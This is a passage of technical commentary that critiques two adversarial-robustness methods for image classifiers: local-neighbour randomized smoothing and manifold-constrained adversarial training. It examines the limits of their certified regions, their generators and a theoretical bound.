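Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction. Niazi and colleagues find an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the data and add noise only in the directions in which these neighbours vary, in proportion to the variation. The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions of greatest variation. In a test on 100 photographs of faces, the classifier had to decide whether the person was smiling. At the largest noise level, σ, their method certified the correct answer for 86% of images. Ordinary smoothing certified 45%, because it had begun to answer "no smile" regardless of the face. The same σ gives different amounts of noise in the two methods, but the team reports that restricting noise to the local directions also helped when the amounts matched.

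The guarantee covers only changes made up entirely of the neighbours' differences, which excludes practically every ordinary attack because some part of the change lies outside those directions. It also holds only while the noise pattern stays fixed at the original image. If someone submits the altered image as a new input, the method finds new neighbours and builds a new smoothed classifier, which may give a different answer.

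The covered region is also small. With 100 noisy copies and the paper's confidence level, it extends at most 1.5 local standard deviations from the image. The 500 neighbouring real faces are each about 22 of these standard deviations from their average, so the region extends only about 7% of that distance. The method also doesn't check that the true label stays the same. Niazi and colleagues note that their noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, although the task is to detect smiles. A classifier guaranteed to give the same answer throughout the region could therefore be making the same mistake as one that still answers 3 when the digit has become a 5.

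The method also finds neighbours by pixel distance, which works for faces in a standard position but much less well for photographs in general, where moving an object slightly can change most of the pixels.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, change the training attack instead. They study datasets in which some classes have very few images, so that attacks can easily move into regions with no data. Their attack maximises

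L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · (squared distance from the manifold of class y),

within the usual pixel budget. The penalty λ discourages perturbations that leave the manifold. The distance refers to the network's internal features, and a small generator for each class stands in for the manifold. Combined with a second change, which spreads the classes more evenly, the method was more robust under AutoAttack than earlier ones on three such datasets.

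The generators may model the manifold poorly. As the paper describes their training goal, each generator has to match random codes to unrelated images of its class. The best solution is to produce the class average for every code, which would reduce the manifold to a single point.

Xian and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the error under ordinary attacks by the error under their penalised attack plus a term that shrinks like 1/λ. They assume that the data lie on the class manifolds and that regions far away have negligible probability, but an attacker can still choose inputs from those regions. When λ is very large, the penalised attack stays on the manifold, so a network that is perfect there and fragile everywhere else would withstand it and still fail under ordinary attacks. The bound can therefore hold in general only for attacks that stay near the data, and the paper's abstract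 limits the claim to "high-density semantic regions".
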